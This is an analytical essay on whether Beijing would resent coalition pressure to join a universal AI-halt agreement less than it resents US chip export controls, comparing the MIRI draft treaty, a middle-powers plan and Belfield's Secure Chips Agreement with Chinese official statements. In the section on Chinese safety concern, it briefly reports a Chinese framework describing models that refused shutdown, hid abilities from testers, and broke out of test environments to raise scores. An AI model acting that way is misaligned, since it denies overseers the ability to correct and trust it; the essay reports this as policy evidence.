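# Would China resent pressure to join universal AI safety rules less than it resents containment?

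## Two kinds of pressure on China's AI programme

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad, to restrict sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI systems and the machines that make those chips. American officials justify the controls on grounds of national security, and Chinese officials call this an abuse of the concept. A few AI researchers have drafted plans that would use many of the same tools for a different purpose. A group of states would agree to limits on the most dangerous AI development, follow those limits themselves, and put trade and technology pressure on other countries until they joined. Would Beijing resent this pressure less than it resents the American controls?

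The answer matters to anyone who wants a halt agreement, a proposed international agreement to stop development towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) while allowing existing and narrow AI. A halt would achieve little if it left out a country able to build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If America and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause on other countries, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. A halt therefore needs nearly every country to join eventually, but it may well have to begin without some major power, and its founders would then need a way to get that power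 to join. If pressure makes Beijing more determined to continue, they will have strengthened the programme they wanted to stop. No state has yet made China an offer of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect.

Pressure on China's AI programme can range from containment to universal rules. Containment is meant to keep a rival weaker for as long as it is a rival, whatever it does. A universal rule binds every state on the same terms, including the states that enforce it. The American controls are close to containment, though they fit the definition less neatly than their critics and defenders tend to suggest.

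### The American controls, October 2022 to December 2026

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the main aim of the 2022 controls as limiting the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end data-centre chips. Washington acted largely alone at first, and allies joined later. From the start, one reason for the controls was military, since the same chips serve defence and intelligence systems as well as chatbots. The other was relative power. According to Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, officials had already concluded that hosting the world's leading AI companies and most of its data centres would strengthen the United States, above all against China. China could at least offer promises about military use, but it has none to offer that would stop it being a rival.

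In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, widened them by barring exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the wording left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips that stayed in another country, such as Malaysia. Many companies assumed that this was allowed. Miller cites estimates that rented capacity abroad now supplies a fifth of the AI computing power of Chinese technology businesses.

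US policy on chip sales to China went back and forth. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, had made its H20 processor to comply with the limits on exports to China. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reversed the decision three months later. In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. BIS then changed its licensing policy in January 2026, from presuming it would refuse applications to reviewing them case by case.

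The terms of that review show what the relief depended on. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists them:

- Exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity that goes to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
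- Third parties in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips that pass through the United States on the way carry a 25% tariff.

None of this requires the Chinese government to do anything. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the change in January, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In 2026 Washington moved back towards restriction. In June an order cut foreign nationals off from two models made by the American AI company Anthropic, extending the restrictions from hardware to finished AI systems. On 16 November BIS filed a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives significant computing power to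 companies with headquarters in China. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. According to the National Law Review, BIS also takes the position that its 2023 rule already forbade renting computing power to these Chinese companies, which would mean that some companies had been breaking the law for three years while believing they complied with it.

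BIS (2026) said in its press release that the purpose was to stop Chinese firms from getting around existing limits through third countries, so that nobody exploits sensitive technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". The release ends with the bureau's standing mission description, which includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", an aim that a foreign government can satisfy only by falling behind.

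As of early December 2026 the remote-access rule is in force. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the administration never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Congress is pressing for more. Lawmakers of both parties have demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explain how advanced chips reached China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026), and he has agreed to answer senators behind closed doors on 17 December. The Business Times' *Senator says US Commerce Secretary Lutnick will not testify on Nvidia* quotes one of those senators, John Kennedy, complaining that the United States had spent billions "trying to contain China's access" to chips and chipmaking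 equipment.

Through all these changes, Washington has published no condition that China could meet to end the controls. The November rule applies according to where a company or its parent has its headquarters, regardless of the company's safety practices. It covers China because China belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell sales could follow once those chips are no longer the most advanced. That relief would depend on the age of the chip, so China would only have to wait.

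The controls have loosened twice, however, which should not have happened if they were pure containment. The H200 decision followed a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* calls the result a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. So the Chinese government can bargain for relief, at least under this president. But it cannot earn relief by limiting its own AI programme, because the controls contain no demand about Chinese AI policy. They therefore lack what theorists of coercion call an assurance, which is the promise, implied in any coercive demand, that the penalty will stop if the target complies.

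### Three designs that offer a way in

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, assumes that the United States and China would lead a coalition together. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later.

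The limits are strict. The agreement measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new model of that size would be illegal in both China and the United States. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Verifying that members keep the limits would depend on finding the world's AI chips and moving them into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, no one could assemble more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

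Pressure in this design falls mainly on states outside the agreement. It begins with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, moves on to sanctions and visa bans, and could end in active disruption of a dangerous project. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Membership would also have drawbacks, and one that Scher and colleagues list is that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

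Under this plan, then, China is a founder and helps to apply the pressure. Whether it would resent being pressed becomes a question only if it declines to join. The plan would then lose half its leadership and much of the influence meant to draw in other countries. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. If China declined, the United States could still go ahead with its allies under the same articles and thresholds. But China would then face an agreement that it had refused to help found and that its main rival enforced, and it is far from obvious that the identical wording would matter much to Beijing.

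A plan for middle powers would start without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories made up at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, a threshold meant to be large enough to hurt a superpower and small enough to reach without one. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. Older treaties have also restricted trade with states that had not joined, through clauses called non-party provisions, but this plan goes much further. As a non-member's AI research grew more dangerous, members would escalate to stronger export controls, targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

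The agreement would publicly list the red lines and the penalty for crossing each. All members would impose the penalties together, so a penalised country would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. China and the United States would face the same treatment. The hope is that each superpower would realise that joining first would isolate its rival. Joining would end the penalties against a country and place it under a verification system, which could be borrowed from the MIRI draft.

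On paper this comes closer than anything else to a universal rule that China's rival did not make, but Beijing might see two weaknesses in it. First, middle powers cannot seriously compete to build superintelligence, so a limit that bound everyone equally in law would take almost nothing from them. Second, the coalition would rely on countries that already take part in American chip controls. Belfield lists the states that hold the key steps of the chip supply chain as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a coalition without Washington would need several of the other four for its own controls to hurt. The same Dutch and Japanese firms would then be refusing to sell China the same machines.

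Belfield's own proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement of September 2024, is the most modest of the three. It would let large training runs continue under supervision rather than halt them. An international AI agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safeguards and monitor them. Parties to the agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that had passed the agency's safeguards process. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose third article ties exports of nuclear material to safeguards in the same way.

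Only a handful of countries would need to take part, because so few make the chips. The arrangement would therefore resemble a supplier club, a group of exporting states that agree on what to withhold from others and whom to admit. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. He expects the objection that the whole scheme is hostile to China, and replies that this would not be completely fair, because the controls at the time cut off all access to advanced chips, while the agreement at least offers a path to loosening them.

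That is a fair point, but the path guarantees little. If an excluded country comes into compliance, participating states "can reassess", so the decision remains theirs. The order of the phases may be a bigger obstacle. Belfield would build the agreement out of the existing export controls in four phases, beginning with a chip registry, then custody checks and audits, then security features on the chips themselves. Access would depend on taking part in the agency only in the fourth phase. For years, China would therefore see only the current controls with better enforcement, and would have to trust that the rest would follow.

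| | Who must keep the limits | Who faces the pressure | What joining brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls, December 2026 | Exporters and data centres with Chinese customers; American AI training has no limit | Firms with headquarters in China and other listed countries | There is nothing to join |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | All members, the US and China first | Mainly states outside | Security, AI infrastructure for permitted uses; for China, a founding seat on the council |
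| Middle-powers agreement | All members | Outsiders, both superpowers included | An end to trade limits and sanctions |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Participating states, through safeguards | States that the agency has not found compliant | The right to buy advanced chips |

### What "framing" runs together

These plans differ from the American controls in at least five ways, not just in presentation. Adopting some of them would require far larger concessions than adopting others.

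The stated reason for export controls is the easiest part to change. BIS could reissue its November rule with a preamble about extinction risk and leave every licence requirement unchanged. Chinese officials would presumably notice that only the preamble was different.

The two kinds of pressure also differ in whether the enforcer accepts the same limit. American controls do not limit American training, and the H200 terms specifically protected American supply. Under the MIRI thresholds, the leading US companies would have to stop making larger models. A government that accepts such a loss gives some proof that its stated reason is sincere, which it cannot do through wording alone.

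A path to membership is a set of published conditions. Once a state meets them, the pressure on it ends and it gains the rights of a member. A plan can offer one of these results without the other. An export licence offers neither, because it permits one sale to one buyer, and the next administration may refuse the next sale.

An American government would find it hard to let Beijing help write a treaty, judging by the reaction when Chinese companies commented on a sales licence. In early 2026 the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, received edits, and put the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nobody has established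 that the department adopted any of the changes, but the news in December added to complaints in Washington that the administration was too accommodating. All three designs were drafted outside China. The MIRI draft would at least let China take part in negotiations before signature, while the middle-powers agreement would present it with a finished text.

The last feature is who applies the pressure. The same penalty could come from the US Commerce Department, from a group of American allies, or from a coalition that included states with no stake in the rivalry. Beijing may find it hard to tell the first two apart, for the reason given above about Dutch and Japanese machines.

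The designs combine these features differently. A middle-powers agreement would bind its enforcers and spare neither superpower, but China would have played no part in writing it. Without China, the MIRI agreement would have an enforcer that looks sincere but is also the worst possible one from Beijing's point of view. Evidence about one feature is therefore of little use in judging the others. For example, a study that gives people a new reason for a sanction cannot show how they would react if the sanctioning country also gave something up.

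### How backlash would show itself

Backlash means resistance caused by the pressure itself. Its four forms are hostile official statements, retaliation, a harder policy, and greater public support for defiance. Each appears in different evidence, and one sometimes increases without the others.

Retaliation also hurts the country that retaliates, so it is better evidence of resentment than talk. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the ban as a response to the Biden administration's latest chip restrictions. China's August 2026 package, described in China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), combined tighter controls on drone exports, a security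 review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties on six American entities. It responded to a series of US measures, so no one can say how much of it the chip controls provoked.

Chinese policy hardens more slowly, but this probably matters most for a halt agreement because it changes what China can later do without. Nvidia's H200 chip is the clearest case. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House committee that took the lawyer's testimony. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In August it let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case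 licences, but most of the chips each company had permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry.

China took this harder line while the United States was relaxing its controls, and the policy denied Chinese companies chips they wanted. This is strong evidence of determination, but less clearly evidence of resentment. A government building a domestic chip industry has reasons other than resentment to turn away imports, and any cautious buyer would hesitate over a supplier whose government had stopped and restarted sales within three months.

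Public opinion is the form of resentment that researchers can test most directly, by telling randomly chosen groups different things about a sanction and comparing their answers. It also has the least direct influence on policy. Chinese leaders do not face voters, and public anger at foreign pressure may limit what they can concede without determining their policy.

Official statements are the easiest evidence of resentment to collect, but the weakest on their own. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, a day after BIS filed its remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied", accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, and promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Washington went ahead on 19 November. Five days later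 the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points to reasons outside the chip dispute, including Xi's wish for calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027. The restraint does not show acceptance, since a researcher at the ministry spoke of "having some patience" and left open the possibility of later action.

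The wording is also almost formulaic. In June, when the Commerce Department moved to close what it called regulatory loopholes in the chip trade, the ministry had already complained of abused export controls, a false appeal to national security and damage to global supply chains (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). We cannot judge how much worse one measure is than another from complaints that hardly vary with the measure, but they can still show which features officials choose to attack. In June officials demanded an end to "discriminatory measures against China". A rule that also bound the United States would at least have to answer that objection to unequal treatment.

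## The case that common safety rules would be resented less

Four arguments support the view that Beijing would resent pressure to join a common safety rule less than it resents American export controls. Advocates of a halt agreement have made parts of these arguments, usually while discussing something else, such as whether a treaty could work. None of them depends on China welcoming the pressure.

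### A limit that its authors also accept

The first argument assumes that Chinese officials are sincere when they object that American measures discriminate against China. When Washington withholds chips that American companies still use, it insults China by treating it as the dangerous party and threatens it by leaving it weaker against its rival. A halt agreement would not single China out, because it would require both countries to give up the same thing. It would also be less threatening, since a country without superintelligence has much less to fear if its rival has none either.

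President Xi (2026) gave this case some support in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He was objecting to unequal treatment rather than to limits as such, and in the same passage he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control.

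MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts MIRI's proposed agreement with plans based on nuclear non-proliferation, which try to keep a dangerous technology away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The agreement would stop everyone, including superpowers and international corporations, from developing the technology.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that equal limits mean equal losses. A halt would roughly freeze each country's position, and on present form American companies would be ahead when it began, by around six months on Scher and colleagues' estimate. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks Chinese models are now approaching the frontier. So the United States would give up its lead, and China would give up its chance to overtake. Beijing could see the same rule as a real American sacrifice or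 as a rival's attempt to stop the race while still in front.

### Pressure that ends when a country joins

The second argument concerns incentives. Suppose, in made-up units, that a country loses 10 from trade penalties and would lose 6 by stopping its most dangerous AI work. Under containment, the penalties stay whatever the country does, so stopping would raise its total loss to 16. It can reduce its losses only by needing less from abroad, for example by making its own chips. If the penalties end when the country joins the rules, it loses 6 instead of 10, so even a government that hates the arrangement has a reason to sign.

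China's response to the present controls largely fits this argument. American-led restrictions have spurred it to build its own technology, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), and Beijing has even restricted imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved.

But being able to join does not remove China's older reason to become self-sufficient. If domestic chipmaking cut the harm done by the penalties from 10 to 5, staying out would again be better for China than joining. Four years of controls have already pushed China toward self-sufficiency, so an offer made now would probably carry less weight than the same offer made in 2022. The value of continuing can change too. Even the plan for middle powers concedes that complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach. The calculation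 also assumes Beijing believes the penalties would end if it joined.

The argument also explains compliance better than resentment. A government may sign because it would lose more by refusing, and still be furious about it. If the argument is right, China has less reason to harden its policy, which is the form of backlash that matters most for a halt. But the argument gives little reason to expect milder official statements or a calmer public.

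### Compliance as statesmanship

A leader who looks weak giving in to a rival can describe the same concession as leadership if he makes it by joining a world body. Chinese officials already use the language this would require. In his July speech Xi called China "a responsible major country" that provides the world with public goods in AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that the foreign leaders who spoke after him praised China for "demonstrating the responsibility of a major country". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, backed a leading role for the United Nations and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

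But all of this credit was for things China had given or founded. Governments signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai, at the July conference. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thinks it may attract developing countries wary of being "rule-takers in institutions they didn't build".

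Beijing could easily feel the same wariness. The argument requires a body that Chinese leaders could plausibly claim as partly their own. They could say that of a United Nations agreement, or of one that gave China a founding seat, as MIRI's draft does, but they would struggle to say it of a coalition that had penalised China until it joined. The argument is therefore weakest when China joins under pressure, which is the case in question here, and strongest when China joins early without being pressed.

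### A fear that Chinese leaders already voice

Chinese officials reject national security as a reason for export controls, but they can hardly dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, because they raise it themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated in October, collects evidence of this. The most detailed item is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 drew it up under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

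The items carry very different authority:

| Item in MIRI's memo | Relevant content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" | State policy, from the top leader |
| Premier Li Qiang, July 2025 | The world needs a broadly agreed governance framework as soon as possible | State policy |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Reckless competition between countries could end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore | State policy |
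| Ambassador Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments | State policy |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Support for UN talks on an international institution to govern AI | State policy |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | International cooperation is the best way to address many AI risks | A joint declaration that China signed |
| Xi's agreement with President Biden, November 2024 | AI should not control nuclear weapons | A leaders' commitment on one narrow matter |
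| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI may develop faster than humans can foresee or control | Official technical guidance |
| China AI Safety & Development Association, since February 2025 | AI governance is vital to the future of humanity | A network of leading institutions that acts as China's AI safety institute |
| Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, computer scientists | Advanced AI will deceive people (Yao) and could cause human extinction (Zeng) | Individual opinion |
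| Xiao Qian, security scholar at Tsinghua University | China and the United States should build trust to address existential risks | Individual opinion |

Official statements have grown more specific over time. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina that the July speech was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In the new framework, TC260 describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also wants research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

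Chinese regulators have begun to act on some of this concern. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The framework itself is probably not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the previous edition as non-binding guidance, though they expected China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

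The scientists speak only for themselves, but the leadership listens to some of them. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that humans could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Other advisers are less worried. In November 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports this ranking and a proposal by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to let the central government suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. Zhou's proposal comes closest in spirit to a halt agreement, but it is one scholar's opinion.

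The weakest step in this argument is the one from fearing a loss of control to accepting a halt. None of the official statements in MIRI's memo includes a request to stop developing more powerful AI. Zhang Jun's stop button comes closest, but he was talking about keeping systems under human command. In the framework, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. A government can put innovation first and still sincerely fear losing control if it believes that standards and testing will be enough.

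MIRI also leaves out the parts of its Chinese sources that matter most to the question of resentment. It quotes Xi on keeping AI "always under human control" but not his next sentence, which is about overstretching national security. It quotes the framework on self-improving AI but not a clause that lists export controls among AI safety risks. In that clause, TC260 accuses certain countries of using export controls and other unilateral coercive measures to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. A coalition that withheld chips from China for the sake of AI safety would be using a method that Chinese guidance already classes as a threat to AI safety. Its members could answer that the complaint concerns *unilateral* measures and that theirs were collective, but it is unclear whether anyone in Beijing would accept the distinction.

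### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word in all these documents, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates it with both words. Critics of the optimistic reading think this ambiguity hides a real disagreement. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined AI safety standards that the cyberspace regulator released in March 2025. Under these standards, developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Sample questions co-written by one of the bodies behind the standards treat Taiwan's democratisation as a way of undermining national unity.

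Ten companies that helped with these standards had also signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, which some Western researchers took as a sign that the two countries' views were converging. Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised the government's work. He concludes that the Chinese state puts political control first, regardless of what its companies sign.

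Sheehan and Singer, whose work Colville disputes, accept much of this. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. They differ from Colville in thinking that the growing attention to weapons and loss of control is also real.

The evidence since then favours them on this narrower point. TC260 describes models that refuse to shut down and models that break into outside computers to improve their test scores, and neither risk has anything to do with socialist values. The objection is stronger against the larger claim that Chinese leaders fear the same thing as MIRI. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she finds it unclear whether the leadership worries about AI systems with aims of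 their own. According to Outlook India, Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, draws the contrast more sharply. It argues that Americans see the risk as AI escaping human control, while Chinese officials see it as AI escaping the order of state and society, which American technology controls could help bring about. The commentary also highlights two of the framework's principles for trustworthy AI, respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Penalties that last until a country joins would fairly literally force it to take a side. Beijing could therefore accept the reason for a common rule and still cite that right to reject the pressure.

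### Shared threats and growing numbers

MIRI responds that a bad enough threat makes such disagreements unimportant. *The Coalition* lists rivals who allied against a common enemy: Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that states would accept the sacrifices of a halt and work with their rivals if they took superintelligence as seriously as earlier governments took the Nazis.

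The argument depends mostly on that "if". MIRI concedes that people could fairly object that the threat is neither clear nor external. It expects the threat to become clearer with time, and it imagines either the United States or China being fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. At present, each government can also point to the other's AI as the danger. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called advanced American models a serious risk to Chinese critical infrastructure, Outlook India reports.

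Scientists from both sides have identified a threat that looks more like a common enemy. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). But keeping dangerous tools from such groups is a non-proliferation problem, and the great powers could work on it together without halting any work of their own.

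The comparison with wartime alliances is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce resentment. MIRI says a coalition exists to defeat a threat, whereas an ordinary defence pact tries to deter one. A state that kept developing superintelligence would then be part of the threat the coalition had formed to defeat. If China were that state, it would have more to fear from the coalition than from the US Commerce Department. The methods would also be familiar, since MIRI's agreement keeps export controls and the threat of enforcement, even though MIRI rejects non-proliferation as a model.

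The middle-powers plan relies more on the number of members than on fear. Each new member makes trade inside the group more valuable and staying outside more costly, until being the last one outside is too costly for either superpower. The plan is designed to avoid antagonising anyone while the coalition is small, but after that it assumes that a government facing rising costs will join. Those costs could instead convince Chinese leaders that other countries were encircling them, and neither this plan nor *The Coalition* gives a reason to think joining is the more likely reaction.

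A critic of another treaty plan complained that writing on treaty incentives tends to treat signatories as abstract geopolitical variables, and that habit is behind this gap. The plan was *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The critic asked how such a plan would be received in Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. Part of the answer was that tact matters. A treaty can't openly state that its members distrust China's local officials, but it can offer those officials equipment and training, which would let outsiders see more of what they do.

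This slightly supports the case for common rules, because it suggests that Beijing might accept a measure under one description that it would refuse under another. But the example concerns inspections under a treaty that China had already signed. To get China to sign an agreement and stay in it, the critic recommends strict sanctions or trade restrictions, together with prestige, market access and advanced chips, but does not consider how China's leaders would view the sanctions.

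## The case that Beijing would react to the pressure whatever its label

Many specialists on China and AI would expect little to change if the pressure were justified differently, though their reasons differ. Some think Beijing would judge the pressure by who applied it and what they withheld. Others think resentment is irrelevant, because Chinese policy will change only when the United States is too far ahead to catch. Scholars at Tsinghua University object mainly to sanctions imposed while the two sides are supposed to be negotiating. Almost all of these people were writing about the American controls or official AI talks, so applying their arguments to a halt agreement takes some inference.

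### The same chips, withheld by the same governments

Suppose a coalition announces that it will withhold advanced chips until China accepts limits on AI development. Chinese officials would see the same Dutch and Japanese firms withholding the same chipmaking machines as under containment. They could not verify the coalition's motives, since a government that wanted to contain China would also be willing to cite safety.

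Such an announcement should do little to change a careful observer's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese analysts begin 80% sure that the pressure is containment. A coalition that sincerely feared superintelligence would certainly cite safety, and one bent on containment would do so 90% of the time. After the announcement, the analysts should still be about 78% sure.

Beijing may also judge new safety rules by the history of the American controls. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo traces those controls partly to compute governance, the idea that governments can manage AI by controlling the chips it runs on. He says supporters of the idea worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, then came to focus on China. This is one critic's account, and American officials had military and strategic reasons for the controls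 from the start. But if Chinese officials find his account plausible, they will expect the next general safety rule about chips to end up aimed at China.

Triolo also attacks a plan much like the offer of membership. Some supporters of export controls want to isolate America's worst adversaries until they would be better off accepting "the same bargain as the rest of the world". He predicts a "rude awakening" for these supporters. Whether or not he is right, people who want the United States to win the race have already made this offer, and a halt coalition would be repeating it.

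Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mixed the two purposes again in September 2026. In one essay, he called for a global slowdown in AI development and for the United States to keep its limits on chip sales to China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-backed Global Times replied that the safety language hid an aim to curb China's AI, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. Because Amodei asked for both at once, the reply doesn't show how Beijing would have answered the call to slow down on its own.

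Distrust of this kind can grow even when neither side means harm, a problem that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, a rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, and the rival's precautions then leave both less safe. Chips are especially prone to this dilemma because the same ones can run a chatbot or a cyberattack. A chip shortage feels the same in Beijing whether foreigners caused it because they feared extinction or because they saw China as a rival.

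Under a halt agreement, the spiral might start with members announcing that they may disrupt dangerous projects in countries that have not joined. China, as a non-member, would then move its data centres somewhere harder to find and attack. Members would take the concealment as a sign that China has something to hide, and tighten the pressure. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, which describes the underlying paradox that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecure both may become. Triolo fears a worse outcome. If Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have.

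### A halt that keeps the leader ahead

The objection that equal limits would lock in an American lead matches how leading Chinese military strategists see arms control, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire writes that these strategists see such negotiations as a "struggle" in which strong countries try to keep whatever edge they have. They also think the Soviet Union declined partly because of what it conceded to Washington. He is sure that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control.

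These strategists could object specifically that a halt agreement would leave existing AI in use. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Chinese officials fear Anthropic's Mythos model as a potential weapon against China and question why the company denies China access for normal purposes. Under a halt at MIRI's thresholds, the United States would still have Mythos, but a Chinese company probably could not legally train a model to match it, since even DeepSeek-R1 is over the limit.

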